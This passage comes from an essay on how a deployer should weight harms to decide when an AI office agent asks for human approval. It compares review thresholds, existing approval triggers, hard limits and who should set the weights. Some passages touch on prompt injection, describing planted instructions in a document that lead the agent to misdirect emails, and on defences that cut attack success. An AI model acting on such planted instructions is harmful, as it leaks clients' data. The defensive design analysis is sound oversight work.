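The threshold also depends on how many errors reviewers stop. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares several ways of presenting an approval request. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests and stopped the other 45%. With a display designed around the consequences of the action, they approved 29 of 120 and stopped about 76%. If the office agent's reviewers stopped only 45% of errors, the threshold would rise from 375 minutes to 667. At 12 minutes per record, the agent would then ask about five emails instead of 15, because reviewing the emails with 50 records would no longer be worth the time.

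A chronological log with the same facts led to 39 unsafe approvals, and the difference between 39 and 29 could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. But half of the requests in each condition were unsafe, and a reviewer who sees one bad email in a hundred would probably be less alert. Participants using the consequence display also refused 14% of the harmless requests, compared with 8% for the conventional prompt. If each mistaken refusal wastes 10 minutes, a 14% refusal rate adds an average of about 1.4 minutes per harmless email.

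### What existing designs use instead

Many agents already in use decide when to ask for approval by the type of action, not the amount of harm. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the usual triggers. In its restricted mode, Google's Gemini CLI asks before every action. OpenAI's Codex can work freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment, and asks before an action that would reach outside it. Other products let users write rules about which tools need approval. Under any of these triggers, an agent would normally treat an email with 5 records the same as an email with 150.

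*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that asks for approval before taking actions it can't undo. The developer uses their own judgment to label each type of action in advance. Uploading a file is labelled always irreversible, so it always needs approval, while scrolling never does. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a language model follows written instructions to judge whether that particular click needs approval. If a developer labelled sending email as always irreversible, the agent would ask about all 100 emails.

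The prototype can also ask the user for help or clarification, but the team says no clear signal shows when it should. They chose the wording of the instruction for asking by trying out the system informally.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) bases its thresholds on past behaviour. It sorts earlier tasks into types and records how many actions each task took, how many of those changed data or contacted a third party, and how much text the model processed. For a new task, it sets each threshold at the 95th percentile of similar tasks. If the agent exceeds a threshold, the system holds the action, tells the agent to reconsider and raises the threshold by half. Together with strict limits taken from the user's request, this method cut the success rate of attacks on one security benchmark from 38.7% to 16.5%.

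Unusual behaviour is a useful sign of an attack, but it doesn't measure harm. If a deployer used the same percentile for records, the system would flag the five largest emails whether a record was worth 4 or 60 minutes.

Du and colleagues also keep running totals over a whole task, which an approval rule that considers each action separately would miss. Suppose one wrong entry in the address book would send all 60 of the five-record emails to a stranger. At 12 minutes per record, each email would do 60 minutes of harm, and together they would do 3,600. If there is a 1% chance that the entry is wrong, one 3-minute check would prevent almost 29 minutes of harm on average. The software should treat actions that share a possible mistake as a single action.

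Zhou and colleagues measured the inputs to their model, which counts only time. A pilot study with ten people supplied the times for checking a result and finding an error, and trial runs supplied the agent's accuracy, such as 87.5% per step for online shopping. They suggest also counting money, emotional burden and risk when a step has to be redone, and harm weights could be included there. But their checks come after a step, which is too late if the agent has already emailed the wrong person. They also propose mandatory checks for high-stakes actions.

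The formula in *Proactive Service Agents* looks most like an approval rule with harm weights. It takes the benefits of an action and subtracts penalties for interrupting, questioning, acting wrongly and invading privacy, each multiplied by its own coefficient. Designers have to set these coefficients in advance, and could use swing weighting or trade-offs to do so.

The framework also lets a designer set a budget for each kind of cost. A budget implies a shadow price, which is how much one more unit of the budget would be worth. Suppose the deployer allows 45 minutes of review for the 100 emails and uses them on the largest ones. Reviewers will then see 15 emails, the same number as if each leaked record were weighted at between 7.5 and 18.75 minutes of review. The budget therefore implies a rate in that range, even if nobody discussed one.

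*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) scores the demand that an agent's questions place on the user's attention. Each question adds one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it isn't worth asking. The researchers chose these proportions before collecting any human judgments. They then had people compare pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. Excluding ties, people's judgments of which conversation took more effort matched the formula 75% of the time.

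Another number represents how much task success a user would give up to save one unit of attention. Since users differ, Zhang and colleagues use 0.03 only as an illustration and also report break-even values. In their customer-service tests, limiting agents to between one and three questions lowered the average task score from 49.4 to 44.7 and the demand on users' attention from 29.5 to 13.7 on a 100-point scale. The limit therefore suits anyone who would give up more than about 0.3 points of task score to save a point of attention.

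A deployer can use break-even values for harm in the same way. The analyst can ask the manager whether preventing the exposure of one record is worth more than 7.5 minutes, and whether it is worth more than 18.75 minutes, instead of asking her for an exact rate. If she says yes to the first question and no to the second, the agent should ask for approval on 15 of the 100 emails. This is quicker than a full interview, though her answers may not settle what to do about other emails.

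The burden of review also changes with the reviewer's workload. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who answers their questions about missing information. The model takes as given a separate penalty for notifying the person, answering, searching for the information and delaying a task. The paper proves that no method of ranking the questions is always optimal if it considers each agent separately, because answering one agent delays the others. For the office agent, if a request at a busy time counts as 5 minutes instead of 3, the threshold rises to 625 minutes, and at 12 minutes per record the agent no longer asks about emails with 50 records. The deployer can make this adjustment without changing the harm weights.

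### Learning weights from decisions

A deployer could also fit weights to decisions people have already made. *SAFETYANALYST* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example, a system that decides whether a language model should answer a request. A model lists who might be affected by an answer, what harms and benefits might follow, and how likely, severe and immediate each would be. A formula then combines the list into a harmfulness score using 28 weights, 16 of them for kinds of harmful action, such as deception or invading privacy. The researchers chose the weights that best separated 250 requests labelled harmful from 250 labelled harmless.

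The system classified requests better than its competitors, with an average F1 of 0.81, compared with less than 0.72 for the others. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed harms and false alarms. But defamation received the highest weight of all the harmful actions, ahead of harm to children. This probably reflects the 500 examples more than anyone's values, because the fitting gives high weights to whatever separates the labels. Effects that the model rated as unlikely received weights near zero. That may be fine for sorting requests, but it would ruin an approval rule, because the agent should still sometimes ask about unlikely events, such as a misdirected email.

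Approval logs are a poor source of labels for when an agent should ask. Users of Claude Code approve almost every permission prompt, so a model that always predicted approval would nearly always be right. A refusal usually means the reviewer thought the action was wrong, but it doesn't show how much harm the action would have done. It would be better to ask reviewers, "Should the agent have checked with you about this?"

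Even good answers to that question aren't enough to calculate the weight, because they also depend on the chance of error the manager assumes. Suppose she says yes for emails with 50 records and no for emails with 20. If she assumed a 1% chance of error, her weight is between 7.5 and 18.75 minutes per record. If she assumed 2%, it is between 3.75 and about 9.4. The analyst has to tell her the chance of error before she answers, or her guess about it will affect the estimated weight.

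*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) tests how well a model can predict which data users will let an agent see. The model was right 94.4% of the time when its confidence was high, and 66.9% of the time for users with no history of decisions. But users tended to grant too many permissions, so a model that predicts their choices accurately will also allow too much access.

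Weights learned from everyone's labels together may also misrepresent many of the raters, even if they fit the average rating. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 requests, many of them borderline, from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people lower ones. Personal traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation, much less than the content of the requests did. Even so, models predicted the ratings better when the researchers adapted the models to individual raters.

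The closest work on agents concerns what to do after a mistake. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) estimates weights from people's judgments of competing plans for repairing the damage. People generally preferred fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones, but the weights changed with the situation. For example, speed mattered more in scenarios where agents planned routes through a city. If approval weights change in a similar way, a deployer should fit them separately for each kind of task, such as emails and payments.

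The analyst should test the weights, whatever their source, on decisions that were not used to set them. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) does this with weights for choosing between transplant patients. The fitted weights predicted people's answers well when one option was clearly better. For close calls, the researchers used a language model that was given the weights. An office agent can more simply ask the reviewer whenever the harm is close to the threshold.

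### Harms that people refuse to trade

Some people won't answer a trade-off question. A client may say that no saving of time could justify exposing her medical file. She may object to time as the unit, as the Nevada residents may have objected to money when rebates failed to win their support for a nuclear waste repository. She may object to the company deciding for her, or she may mean that the harm has no upper limit.

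If she means the last of these, an approval request won't give her what she wants. With an unlimited weight, any chance of a leak justifies a review, then a second and a third, because each reviewer misses some errors. The only way to stop the agent from leaking the file is to give it no access to it. If she would accept a very small chance of a leak in return for faster service, her weight is large but finite, and the analyst can try to find it.

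A deployer can also set hard limits, which require approval however low the weighted sum is. For example, the agent might always have to ask before it sends a medical file outside the company, pays into a new bank account or deletes something with no backup. The software should check these limits before it applies the approval rule, so that a low sum can't override them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* recommends a similar order, in which one set of rules blocks dangerous actions outright, another allows low-risk ones, and a person decides about the rest.

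*Proactive Service Agents* expresses hard limits mathematically. An agent may take an action only if it has permission and the chance of a severe loss is no higher than a set level. Suppose the deployer calls a leak of more than 100 records severe and tolerates a 0.5% chance of one. An email with 150 records has a 1% chance of going to the wrong recipient, so the agent can't send it without approval. A review that stops 80% of errors cuts the chance to 0.2%, so the agent can send the email once it is approved.

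An economist might object that such a limit still implies a weight but leaves it unstated. Suppose the agent must ask before it emails a single medical record, although only one such email in a thousand goes to the wrong person. A 3-minute review that stops 80% of errors is worth the time only if exposing the record does at least 3,750 minutes (62.5 hours) of harm. If the deployer doesn't also require a second 3-minute review, it is acting as if the harm were less than 18,750 minutes, assuming the second reviewer would catch 80% of the errors the first missed. Nobody chose these bounds, and the deployer might not be willing to defend them.

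The objection is strong against limits on amounts, and the deployer should calculate what each such limit implies before adopting it. It is weaker against limits that depend on consent. If a client hasn't agreed to let the company share her file, the agent needs her permission even if sharing it wouldn't harm her. *Proactive Service Agents* therefore separates a record of verified permissions from the agent's guesses about what a user would allow.

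Hard limits also protect against bad estimates. If an attacker has planted instructions in a document the agent reads, the chance that its next email is wrong may be close to 100% while the software still uses 1%. At the manager's rate, an email with five records counts as 60 minutes of harm, far below the threshold, so the agent would send it. A rule that the agent must ask before writing to a new address would stop the email without an estimate of the chance of an attack.

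But every limit adds approval requests, and reviewers who see too many stop reading them. A deployer that puts a limit on everything someone feels strongly about may therefore protect all of it less.

### When to elicit the weights again

Many changes require new measurements rather than new weights. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating the agent's accuracy as results come in. Suppose the office agent has sent 10 of its first 1,000 emails to the wrong address, then one of the next 500. Its overall error rate falls from 1% to about 0.73%, and the threshold rises from 375 minutes to about 511. With the weight still at 12 minutes per record, the agent now starts asking at 43 records instead of 32.

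The company needs new weights when the harms or the people change. If the agent starts handling medical files, the old rate for contact details is no use for them. The company may also take on clients who have more to lose from a leak, such as people hiding from a violent former partner. Or a reviewer who used to have spare time may now have to put off urgent work to check emails. Each reviewer minute is then worth more than it was when the manager gave her answers, so every harm measured in minutes needs a lower rate.

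People's answers are harder to interpret after an accident. In the study of data permissions, users became less willing to grant access after the agent made mistakes. They may have decided that a leak was worse than they had thought, or learned that mistakes were more likely. After an accident, the analyst should update the error rate from the logs and tell people the new figure before asking about the weights. Waiting a few weeks may also help, so that the answers don't just reflect how upset people are.

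Between full interviews, a short test can show whether the weights still fit. Every few months, the analyst can show the manager ten recent emails from both sides of the threshold, without saying which ones the agent asked about, and have her mark those she would want to see. If she marks several emails with about 25 records, which the agent sent without asking, the analyst should check what chance of error she assumed. If she assumed 1%, her rate has probably risen above 12 minutes, and the analyst should repeat the interview.

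## Who should supply the weights

The employees would have the office agent ask about 5 of its 100 emails, the manager about 15 and the clients about 40. The deployer has to choose whose rate the agent uses and be ready to defend that choice. It can compare the candidates on four points:

| Candidate | Bears the harm | Pays for review | Knows what the harm is like | Accountable for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
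| User | Only for the user's own work | By waiting | For lost work, but rarely for leaks | To an employer |
| Deployer | Partly, through refunds and lost clients | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Reviewer | No | With effort, on paid time | Sees the mistakes but not what follows | For each decision |
| Developer | Very little | No | From incidents at many companies | Partly |
| Affected parties | Yes | No | Yes, especially after an earlier leak | No |
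| Domain experts | No | No | From data and cases | To their profession |
| General public | Possibly, one day | Indirectly, through prices | Unevenly | No |
| Regulator | No | No | From complaints | To courts and lawmakers |

No candidate for supplying the weights does well on every criterion. The company pays for reviews but bears only part of the harm from a leak. Clients are also harmed, but they don't pay to prevent it.

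### Users, deployers, reviewers and developers

The office agent's users are the employees who give it tasks. An employee knows why an email matters and loses time whenever the agent stops to ask. If a mistake would hurt only her, such as deleting a draft nobody else needs, nobody has a good reason to overrule the weight she gives it. But a leak hurts clients, and an employee in a hurry has little reason to spend time protecting a stranger's phone number.

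Research on what users want partly supports this worry. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 73,093 Reddit posts about using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. About 72% of the posts concerned what the agent could do on its own, whether it worked dependably or what it cost. The rest were about what it could access, whether people could review its actions and who could use it. Fewer than 3% concerned approval steps and other points where a user can intervene. In posts about autonomy, people described giving the agent more access, and one was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it.

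Counting posts is a poor way to measure weights, though. Bills arrive regularly and leaks are rare, so people would write more about cost even if they thought a leak was far worse. One enthusiast can also write dozens of posts. Of the posts that mentioned approval steps, 67.7% described the writer's concern as met, compared with 54.6% of all posts. Posts about the effort of supervising the agent were mostly negative. These users may want to keep control of the agent but have to step in less often.

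*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* gives more direct evidence, from 205 people who trained an imaginary assistant. They let it always share their data in 55.6% of decisions about entertainment but only 22.2% of those about finance, so they distinguished between kinds of harm. But when they wrongly believed that a task required some piece of data, they shared it 78.2% of the time, so a deployer can't treat those approvals as a sign that people would accept the harm. They were also deciding mostly about their own data. They withheld a child's name in 65.1% of requests, so people can be protective of someone else's data, but most people care more about a child than about a client.

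The deployer has a better claim than its employees because it pays for reviews and is held responsible for mistakes. It wastes wages if it sets the weight on records too high and loses clients if it sets it too low. But it bears only some of the costs of a mistake. Suppose a leak costs the company $5 a record in fines and lost business, and an hour of review is worth $100. A company that considered only its own interests would set the weight at 3 minutes per record and have the agent ask at 126 records or more, regardless of how much a leak would harm the clients.

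Larger fines could correct this without anyone eliciting a weight. A cost of $20 a record would lead the same company to use 12 minutes. But if only one leak in four is discovered, a discovered leak has to cost the company $80 a record to have the same effect. A court or a regulator, instead of the company, would still have to decide that $20 is the right figure.

Reviewers know how long a check takes and which mistakes are easy to miss, so they are the best source for two of the other numbers in the approval rule. They know less about the harm that the weights measure. A reviewer can see that an email containing records has the wrong address, but usually doesn't find out what the recipient did with them. Reviewers also have a personal stake in the weights, because higher weights lead to more approval requests, which mean more work for reviewers who are overloaded and more job security for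 those who aren't.

Developers can set sensible default weights for the many companies that will never hold a weighting interview, and they see mistakes across all their customers. But a developer may sell more agents if those agents interrupt people less. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set had the second-highest average, 1.54. A developer also can't know whether a "record" in a particular office is a work email address or a medical history, so people there need to correct even a default set in good faith.

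### Affected parties, the public, experts and regulators

Clients know things about a leak that the company doesn't, such as how long it takes to change a bank account or what it is like to get calls from a former partner. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, argue that lay people can describe how harms play out in their own lives, and that assessments by experts or companies can be biased. They asked members of the public who should do what about ten harms of generative AI in the news. They then merged duplicates, leaving 228 proposals, which a second group of people rated.

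The researchers still made some of the value judgments themselves. To choose the ten harms, they averaged four earlier ratings of each harm, giving severity a weight of 0.4 and the other three ratings 0.2 each. One researcher then replaced three of the top ten with harms that seemed easier to address through policy. A deployer that lists the harms before asking clients to weight them also makes some of the value judgments itself.

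Since clients don't pay for reviews, they have little reason to stop at 60 minutes per record. The analyst can get a client to consider the cost by asking what she would pay to keep her record from being exposed. A 3-minute review costs $5 at the manager's rate and has, on average, a 0.8% chance of preventing a leak, so paying for every review is worthwhile only if her answer is at least $625. The question is useful, but actually charging clients would be a bad way to fund reviews, because they would be paying to protect themselves from the company's mistakes and poorer clients would get less protection.

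Some affected parties, such as strangers who will receive a false message from the agent, can't take part because nobody knows in advance who they are. Someone has to speak for them, and members of the general public can do this reasonably well. Any of them could be a client of one company and a customer of another that passes the cost of reviews on in its prices, so they have reasons to consider both the harm and the cost of reviews. Schuett and colleagues' experts were less keen on input from the public (0.66) than from the people most affected (1.04), and some said that both groups often lack technical knowledge. Technical knowledge matters more for estimating how likely a leak is than for judging how bad it would be, once someone has explained what usually follows a leak.

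Domain experts can supply facts that should inform the weights. A fraud investigator, for example, may know how often criminals use a leaked phone number, and the weight a client gives to such a leak should depend on that. But knowing this gives the investigator no special say over the weight.

A regulator can represent outsiders whom no company will interview, and it can bind companies that would rather not consult anyone. But it knows less than the other candidates about the workplace where the agent is used. A single national weight for "a personal record" would treat a work email address and a salary alike, and agreeing on a separate weight for every kind of record would take years. Regulators may also lean towards caution, because people blame them for a leak they failed to prevent but rarely for thousands of hours of needless checks.

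### How far the groups differ

The deployer's choice among the eight candidates matters mainly if they would give different weights. The 272 experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues judged users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks. They judged developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, the most responsible for addressing those risks. Saeri and colleagues call this a form of moral hazard, in which the people who decide on precautions don't suffer the full consequences of getting them wrong.

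The study's definition of responsibility covers who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. This supports a duty for developers to build agents that can ask for approval, and for regulators to make sure that developers do so, but it doesn't show that either group's values should decide when the agent asks. The study also concerns risks to society, so its finding that users are vulnerable may not hold for an employee whose agent mostly handles other people's data.

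*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,110 members of the public. Each person rated 15 short scenarios from a set of 71, such as "AI creates many jobs". The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public. Relative to benefit, perceived risk also influenced the experts' overall opinion of a scenario less than it influenced the public's. The groups held similar views on AI that makes medical diagnoses but disagreed about AI that decides legal cases.

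This is only a weak reason to expect lower harm weights from AI experts than from the public, because the scenarios had no ranges and nobody had to give up anything to reduce a risk. The public might still agree with the experts that preventing the exposure of one phone number is worth 12 minutes of a reviewer's time.

In *Differences between users' and addiction medicine experts' harm and benefit assessments*, the German drug study, three groups gave actual weights. The patients were in hospital for treatment of drug dependence:

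| Kind of harm | 40 European experts | 36 German experts | 44 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm to the user | 25.9% | 25.0% | 21.3% |
| Psychological harm to the user | 16.0% | 23.5% | 28.3% |
| Social harm to the user | 11.2% | 20.1% | 23.9% |
| Physical and psychological harm to others | 11.6% | 13.0% | 14.1% |
| Social harm to others | 35.5% | 18.3% | 12.3% |

The European experts, who had agreed on their weights as a group, gave harm to others 47% of the total weight. The German experts gave it 31%, and the patients gave it 26%. Because the German experts were much closer to the patients than to the European experts, the patients' lower weight is weak evidence that people who take drugs care less about the harm they do to others. The patients also disagreed among themselves. Their weights for social harm to others had a standard deviation of 7.5 points, more than the 6-point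 gap between their average and the German experts' average. A deployer that interviews one client therefore learns rather little about the others.

These differences hardly affected the results. When the researchers applied the European weights to the patients' and the German experts' ratings, the drugs' ranking barely changed. Drugs that cause a lot of one kind of harm probably tend to cause a lot of the others, so moving weight between harms changes the totals very little.

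But a stable ranking doesn't imply a stable number of approval requests. The three rates for the office agent put the 100 emails in the same order, yet they lead to between 5 and 40 requests. The trade-offs in the drug study also differ. The European weights make the full range of social harm to others 1.4 times as important as the full range of physical harm to the user, while the patients' weights make it 0.6 times as important. If two groups differed by the same factor in how much reviewer time they thought a record was worth, one might value a record at 12 minutes and the other at 28. The agent would then start asking at 32 records for the first group and at 14 for the second.

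The ranking is enough only if the deployer has already fixed a budget for reviews. Employees, the manager and clients would then all choose the same emails for review, but they would have to argue about the budget.

### One choice or many

Even people who agree on how harmful a leak would be may disagree about how to treat a small chance of one. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma connects this to what she calls the moral proxy problem, the question of whose behalf an artificial agent acts on. It could act for the person who would otherwise make the choice, such as the owner of a self-driving car, or for someone who controls many such agents, such as a designer or a regulator.

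Thoma's example is a rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. Going to the second saves 1.5 people on average, but many people would choose the first, and Thoma finds that neither irrational nor immoral. Now suppose a designer has to set a single policy in advance for 100 such choices. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Always choosing the first therefore seems too cautious, even though choosing it for a single rescue seems reasonable.

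The same thing happens with approval requests. An email with 25 records counts as 300 minutes of harm at the manager's rate. A review takes 3 minutes and prevents 2.4 minutes of harm on average, so the agent doesn't ask. An employee sending one such email might still want the review, because 3 minutes seems short for removing most of the danger. Over 10,000 such emails, though, the reviews would take 500 hours and prevent about 400 hours of harm, with less than a 2% chance of proving worth the time.

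Thoma sees drawbacks in both views. If an agent acts for individuals, it can respect their different attitudes to risk, but the overall results will almost certainly be worse. If it acts for a designer or regulator, the overall results improve, but some of its choices will conflict with what people would decide after careful thought. Companies or governments also gain control over decisions that individuals used to make for themselves. She argues that designers can't avoid the issue by saying that responsibility is shared, because they have to frame the decision one way or the other before they can make it. It may also be unfair to hold people responsible for a choice that makes sense only from someone else's position. An employee whose agent leaks 25 records could reasonably object to being blamed for a rule that works out better only over thousands of emails.

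The approval rule is neutral about risk, so it favors the designer no matter who supplies the weights. To reflect clients' aversion to risk with their data, the deployer has to raise H for large leaks.

For the company, the designer's view seems right. Thoma notes that people who face the same kind of risky choice very often may have reason to be neutral about risk, and the office agent sends emails all day. But her argument depends on the choices being independent, and an agent's mistakes may not be. A faulty update from the developer could misdirect emails at thousands of companies on the same morning. Sending many emails then gives much less protection against a very bad total outcome, so a developer or regulator may have good reason to be cautious about such mistakes.

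### Language models as stand-ins

Interviews take time, so a deployer may want to ask a language model what clients would say instead. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, describes a system in which one model plays every member of a panel. For a study of Germany's energy transition, the model first played five experts with different specialities, told to challenge each other and not to agree too quickly. It later played stakeholders who weighed conflicting criteria, such as public acceptance and the speed of building infrastructure, and chose a preferred future.

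Such a panel costs little to run, and a deployer could run it again whenever the agent got a new task. Anyone can look up the reasons behind a number in the transcripts, which total more than 250,000 words. But the transcripts can't show that any real client holds those reasons. A simulated client also fails all four tests, since it can't lose anything in a leak, pay for a review, remember an earlier leak or be held responsible for the result.

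Researchers can check whether a language model's answers at least resemble those of real people. In *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT*, Näslund, Ott and colleagues (2026) gave the same questionnaire once to each of 110 Swedish medical students and 40 times to ChatGPT-4. Both rated heroin, crack cocaine and fentanyl as the most harmful to users of 28 substances. But the students rated snus (a Swedish tobacco product), laughing gas and cannabis as the least harmful, while ChatGPT rated magic mushrooms, DMT and LSD lowest. Their rankings of seven drug classes by harm to society were identical for the world but differed for Sweden.

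ChatGPT's ratings matched those of published expert panels more closely than the students' ratings did, but its training data may well have included the panels' ratings. This suggests that a model may repeat what experts have written more reliably than it predicts what a particular group of people thinks. It would probably rate a leaked medical file as more harmful than a wrong date for a party. It is less likely to predict how a particular company's clients feel about their phone numbers being leaked, and an approval rule depends on such judgments. Both the students and ChatGPT rated harms instead of making trade-offs between them. The model dates from 2023, so newer ones may do better.

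The choice of model could matter as much as the choice of stakeholder, since GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano implied very different weights for an error when nobody had specified one. A deployer could test a simulated panel by interviewing 20 clients and comparing their rates with the panel's. Until someone has done that, a model is more useful for drafting the questions and suggesting missing harms than for answering on the clients' behalf.

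### Dividing the job

Most of the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues didn't want a single group to set thresholds. They strongly rejected leaving it to AI companies alone (−1.43), mildly rejected leaving it to governments alone (−0.42), and favoured panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). The survey concerned thresholds for advanced AI systems as a whole, such as when a company should stop developing a model, and not single actions by an agent. A panel has time to discuss a new model but not each email an agent wants to send, though it could set the rates that the agent applies.

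Affected parties or a regulator could set a minimum weight, which users and deployers may raise but not lower. This would also solve a problem that Thoma takes from a debate about self-driving cars. If every owner chooses the car's ethical settings, each may pick selfish ones, even though all of them would prefer that everyone pick considerate ones. Similarly, departments that share clients could each give their agents low harm weights to save a little review time, damaging the company's reputation. A minimum would stop them from setting the weights too low.

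If the clients' representatives want 60 minutes per record and the company offers 12, a minimum of 20 leads to the same 40 requests for the 100 emails as 60 would. The clients then get all the protection they want for these emails even if the company doesn't agree to 60. Compared with the manager's rate, the minimum adds 25 requests and 75 minutes of review and prevents the exposure of four records on average. The two sides can then discuss whether protecting one record is worth 18.75 minutes of review, which is easier than defending 12 or 60 in the abstract.

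A high minimum meant to protect clients could also leave more of their records exposed, because reviewers pay less attention as requests pile up. At the manager's rate, reviewers see 15 emails and, if they stop 80% of errors, prevent the exposure of 10 records on average. With 40 emails to check, they would have to stop at least 57% of errors to protect as many records.

Letting users raise the weight also has a drawback. An employee who sets it at 100 minutes per record would make the agent ask about all 100 emails, and the company would pay for 300 minutes of review. The company could charge the extra time to her department or require her to give a reason. If several groups can raise the weight and none can lower it, the most cautious group sets it for everyone.

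A deployer can also get around a minimum by changing the other numbers in the approval rule. If it claims that a review takes 10 minutes instead of 3, the threshold rises from 375 minutes to 1,250. At 20 minutes per record, the agent then asks about only 5 emails, as it would at the employees' rate. Unlike the weights, the length of a review and the share of errors it stops are facts that an auditor can check, so whoever sets the minimum needs access to the logs. Among the experts in the Oxford survey, the most popular statement was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56).

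Another arrangement has each group weight the harms it bears. Employees would weight their own lost work, the company its money and its reviewers' time, and clients leaks and false messages. This relies on the people who know each harm best, but the weights still need a common unit, and clients could exaggerate their harms because they don't pay for reviewers' time. The analyst can reduce the problem by asking clients only to compare their own harms with each other. This gives them no reason to exaggerate, because giving one harm more weight means giving the other less. The manager thinks misleading one person is 1.6 times as bad as exposing one record. If clients think it is only half as bad as exposing a record, a false message to 25 people counts as 150 minutes instead of 480, and the agent no longer asks before sending it.

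The two sides then have only to negotiate a single exchange rate between clients' harms and reviewer minutes, or a regulator can set it if they can't agree. Schuett and colleagues' experts were almost neutral (−0.03) about a similar split, in which governments set outer bounds and AI companies choose thresholds within them. That split gives affected people no say, which may be why the experts rated it so much lower than they rated the panels.

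Under any of these arrangements, the deployer should sign off on the final rates, because it puts the agent to work. It should also tell clients what the rates are and who supplied them. A client who learns that the agent may put up to 18 people's records at risk without asking can then object or take her business elsewhere before a leak happens.
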